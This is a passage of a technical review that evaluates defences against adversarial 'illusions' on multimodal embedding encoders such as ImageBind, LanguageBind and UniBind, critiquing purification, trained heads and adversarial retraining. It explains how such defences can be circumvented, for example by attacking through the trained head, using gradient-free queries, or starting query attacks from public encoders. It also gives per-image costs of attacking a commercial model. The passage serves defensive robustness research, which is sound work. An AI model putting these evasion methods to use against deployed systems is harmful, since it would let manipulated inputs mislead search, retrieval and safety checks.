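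An attack that fails because its gradients are poor shows little about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper that Akbarian and colleagues cite, makes this point. In it, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences by finding better gradients or replacing the ones the defence had spoiled.

The JPEG result gives another reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues reached an alignment of 0.40 through JPEG compression with only 200 steps. The VAE changes the embeddings of unaltered photographs slightly less than JPEG does (a cosine of 0.93 compared with 0.91), so it should be at least as easy to attack. The VAE may remove adversarial patterns far more selectively, but the attack on it gained so little in 15 times as many steps that it seems more likely to have got stuck.

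A simple check would be to raise the perturbation bound until the attacker could replace the whole photograph with another picture. If the attack still failed, the attack itself would have to be at fault, since some picture of the target would certainly pass through the VAE. Another check would be to use Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack, which needs no gradients. Without such tests, the results support the VAE as a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. The evidence is also limited to images, since sounds and thermal images would need their own purifiers.

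### How weak the encoders are

Defenses that change the input leave the encoder itself as vulnerable as before. In the 2025 benchmark by Liao and colleagues, ImageBind correctly classified only 3.0% of ImageNet photographs under adversarial perturbations bounded by 2/255, and the other binding models did little better.

The researchers used 2,000 examples from each dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, and 1,000 from each of the others. They attacked with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based methods with one that only queries the model, so a model can't pass just by making one kind of gradient useless to the attacker.

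The other datasets gave similar results. ImageBind's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 1.2% on Places365, a dataset of different types of places. LanguageBind's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 0.6% on MSR-VTT videos, and UniBind's fell from 71.8% to 0.0% on three-dimensional point clouds.

ImageBind's apparent robustness on thermal images, which looks like an exception, may come from the attack stalling. Its accuracy fell only from 17.5% to 15.4% when the bound rose from 2/255 to 8/255, as if the attack failed on the same images at both bounds. UniBind's accuracy fell from 8.9% to 0.2% over the same range. Liao and colleagues used only two of the four methods on thermal images because the others need more than two classes, so there was less chance that another method would succeed where one stalled.

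### Small trained heads on a frozen encoder

Liao and colleagues try to repair these models without changing their encoders. They give each modality a small network, called a head, that takes the encoder's embedding and outputs a corrected one. They report results for heads on UniBind.

Training has two stages. The head first learns to reproduce the embeddings of unaltered inputs, so that it starts out changing almost nothing. The researchers then attack the training inputs at a bound of 8/255, save the results, and train the head on their embeddings. They compare three objectives for this second stage:

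- Make the head's output for the altered input match the first-stage output for the unaltered one.
- Raise the altered input's similarity to the correct class vector relative to the others.
- Pull altered and unaltered inputs of the same class together and push other classes away.

The second objective, a cross-entropy loss, gave the most impressive results:

| UniBind | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
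|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no head | 82.9% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs, head | 63.8% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Sounds, no head | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Sounds, head | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Thermal images, no head | 72.9% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Thermal images, head | 74.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Point clouds, no head | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Point clouds, head | 31.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

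With the head, UniBind classifies thermal images better under attack than without one, and better still as the attack gets stronger. No proper attack on the whole system can have this result. Let *A*(ε) be the share of inputs that keep the right label under every perturbation of size ε or less. A perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and the attacker may always choose to change nothing, so

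$$A(8/255)\le A(2/255)\le A(0)$$

Accuracy probably rises with perturbation size because the test perturbations were computed against the encoder alone. Liao and colleagues never say that the attack passed through the head. In a two-class test, an attack on the encoder turns "person" into "background" and the reverse. A head trained on such examples can learn that an exaggerated "background" embedding is really a person, and larger perturbations make this easier to recognise. This helps much less with 1,000 classes of photographs, where the head's gains are small.

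An attacker who included the head in the optimisation could avoid producing the pattern the head had learned. The high scores therefore show that a head can recognise the output of one attack, which is a much weaker property than keeping the right label against any attack.

Another possible problem is that the head was trained on the sounds it was later tested on. ESC-50 has 2,000 recordings, 1,000 of which were used for testing, and according to the paper, training used the full dataset. Despite this possible overlap, the head's accuracy on unaltered sounds fell by 30 points. A version restricted to small LoRA updates kept 70.5% accuracy on unaltered sounds but only 2.3% under attack at 8/255. So the head either barely changed the embeddings and gave little protection, or learned to correct attacked sounds but misclassified many unaltered ones.

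### What a head cannot recover

The head has access only to the embedding, which limits what any training could achieve. If an altered photograph of a person and a real photograph of an empty street have the same embedding, then

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(f(x+\delta))=h(f(x'))$$

whatever the head *h* does. It must treat both as a person or both as a street. The original photograph still shows the person, but the encoder has thrown that information away.

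Real illusions rarely match another embedding exactly, so a head could learn to flag a photograph whose embedding lies implausibly close to a sentence's and reject the target. Restoring the right label would be much harder, because very little information about the original photograph seems to remain in the embedding.

CrossFire's illusions lack even the warning sign because they lie among picture embeddings. At 16/255, the altered photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the generated target picture. A head that accepted the generated picture as a tiger but rejected the illusion would have to change its output sharply between two nearly identical embeddings. It might do that for one known target, but the attacker can generate a new target picture at any time. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that frozen encoders may not be enough when an attack significantly corrupts the embeddings.

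### Retraining the encoders

*RLBind* describes a method that changes LanguageBind's encoders themselves. It starts with FARE, a training method that Schlarmann and colleagues developed for CLIP in 2024. For each input *x*, FARE looks for the altered version *z* whose embedding lies furthest from the original encoder's embedding of *x*, then trains the new encoder φ to reduce that distance:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

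This objective uses no labels and directly trains the encoder to keep the embedding in place. It also keeps the new encoder compatible with the rest of the model, because the text vectors and the other encoders don't change. This compatibility is especially important in ImageBind, where the encoders for all other modalities were trained to match the image encoder.

The second stage adds labels. It trains the encoder to classify both unaltered and attacked inputs correctly, and it adds a term that makes an input's similarities to all the class vectors the same before and after the attack:

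$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(\text{unaltered})+L_{\text{CE}}(\text{attacked})+\lambda\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left|s_i^{\text{unaltered}}-s_i^{\text{attacked}}\right|^2$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the input's similarity to class *i* and *C* is the number of classes. The results below are for encoders trained at a bound of 2/255 with small LoRA updates.

| LanguageBind | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original encoder | 74.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
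| Photographs, FARE | 70.6% | 42.5% | 15.7% |
| Photographs, both stages | 75.4% | 56.8% | 28.5% |
| Sounds, original encoder | 94.8% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Sounds, FARE | 88.3% | 38.5% | 17.3% |
| Sounds, both stages | 88.5% | 41.3% | 18.0% |
| Thermal images, original encoder | 81.7% | 23.9% | 21.2% |
| Thermal images, FARE | 68.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| Thermal images, both stages | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
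| Videos, original encoder | 42.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Videos, FARE | 39.6% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Videos, both stages | 45.3% | 31.6% | 24.7% |

The improvement on photographs is large, and at least part of it is almost certainly real. Accuracy falls as the bound rises, unlike the heads' scores. At 2/255, more than half of the photographs keep the right label, so fewer than half could receive any label the attacker chose from the same list.

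### The thermal score of 90%

The thermal result deserves much less confidence because it appears to rest on only 20 images. *RLBind* reports using the full test sets after the first stage but ten examples per class in the second, and the thermal dataset has two classes. A score of 90% would then mean 18 correct answers, and the 85% that training at 4/255 gave at all three levels would mean 17.

The other scores fit this reading. ESC-50's test portion has eight recordings for each of its 50 classes, or 400 in total, and every sound score after the second stage is a multiple of 1/400. The video scores after that stage all fit a set of 190 clips. The photograph scores would come from about 10,000 images, so sampling error would hardly affect them.

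With 18 correct answers out of 20, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The model got the same number of images right with and without the attack, which is encouraging but far too little evidence for near-perfect robustness. The thermal row after FARE comes from the full test set, so the jump from 48.7% to 90.0% also compares different sets of images.

### What the retraining results leave out

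These tests use the same attack as the training, a version of gradient descent called APGD. A broader set of attacks would probably lower the scores, as Liao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for LanguageBind's original sound encoder suggest.

The encoders also trained on the datasets and classes used in the tests, so it is unsurprising that accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly above the original model's. That rise doesn't show that the model still handles new classes as well as before. In the first stage, which uses no labels, accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by 3 to 13 points across all four modalities. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues predicted that adversarial training would significantly harm accuracy on downstream tasks. The results fit a milder version of that prediction, since the second stage recovered much of the loss on the tasks it trained for.

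The method's special alignment term also accounts for little of the gain. After the first stage, training on labelled photographs with attacked copies gave 56.1% accuracy at 2/255 without the term and 56.8% with it. How much of the encoder can change matters far more. For the version trained at 4/255, *RLBind* reports 57.5% accuracy at that bound with full fine-tuning, compared with 33.2% with LoRA. Even FARE alone reached 49.1% with full fine-tuning.

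None of these tests measures targeted illusions or uses the 16/255 bound from Zhang and colleagues' main attacks on generation. They also compare every input with text. An encoder might keep photographs close to the right class names while losing finer details needed for another task, such as matching a photograph to a particular recording. A useful test would measure the cosine similarity between each input's embeddings before and after the attack, then rerun retrieval between images and sounds.

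### Robustness and invariance

Zhang and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how stable an encoder should be. Suppose any two inputs within a distance *r* must have embeddings within an angle γ. If *r* is too small, an attacker can use a perturbation slightly larger than *r*. If *r* is too large, even images that show different things must have similar embeddings, which makes the encoder too invariant.

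In one example, some changes of more than 0.3 of the pixel range leave an image looking much the same, while some smaller changes turn it into something else. No limit *r* on the size of a change can therefore include the first kind without also including the second.

The example shows that no single limit on pixel changes can determine whether an image's meaning has changed, but this doesn't imply that an encoder must be vulnerable to small perturbations. The main illusions use perturbations of at most 16/255, or about 0.06, and most succeed in classification with much smaller ones. An encoder could be stable at that distance and still respond to the larger changes in the example.

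A rough calculation shows whether a model can resist illusions and still keep different photographs apart. Any photograph can be changed into any other in 16 equal steps, with no pixel value changing by more than 16/255 per step. If no step may rotate the embedding by more than γ, the two photographs' embeddings can be at most 16γ apart. ImageBind places an arbitrary photograph about 65 degrees from the generated tiger picture, so keeping that separation requires a γ of at least 4.1 degrees. The guarantee for an average lead of 0.20 requires a γ below 5.7 degrees. Both conditions can just barely hold at 16/255, but not at 32/255, where there are only eight steps and γ must be at least 8.1 degrees.

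This applies to an encoder that is equally stable everywhere, including on meaningless blends of two photographs. Training only has to make it stable around real inputs, which is easier. But a label that leads a rival by less than about 0.14 would need a γ below 4.1 degrees, so even the smaller bound rules out a guarantee for such a label. The geometry permits considerable resistance to small perturbations, but hardly a guarantee that covers every input and every later task.

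An encoder can safely ignore less input change in modalities where small differences carry meaning. In a depth map, a change of 16/255 can move a distant surface by more than a metre. An encoder that ignored this change would resist an attacker but also miss a real difference in distance. The largest change an encoder should ignore depends on the sensor's precision and what the application needs to distinguish.

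### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence that an attacker can eventually overcome may still be worth having. JPEG compression stops nearly every ImageBind illusion that wasn't designed to survive it, and even one that was ends up much further from its target. After full retraining at 4/255, the model still labels more than half of the photographs correctly when they are attacked at that bound. The attacker must then either make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice, or accept fewer successes.

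Akbarian and colleagues measure the effort an attack takes in optimisation steps or queries. Extra steps are a weak deterrent to someone who can download the encoder, since an ordinary illusion takes a few hundred steps on a gaming graphics card. Forcing that attacker to use a larger perturbation, or to learn how an application processes its inputs, is likely to matter more.

Queries cost money and leave a record with the service provider. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues paid an average of about $1.26 per image for their query-based attack on Amazon's Titan model, which succeeded 30% of the time. Starting from illusions computed on public encoders reduced the cost to $1.08 and raised the success rate to 42%. A defence that made attackers send ten times as many queries would raise the cost to more than $10 per image. That could discourage someone who wants to fill a search engine with thousands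 of altered pictures, but it would do little to deter an attacker who needs only one picture to pass a particular check.
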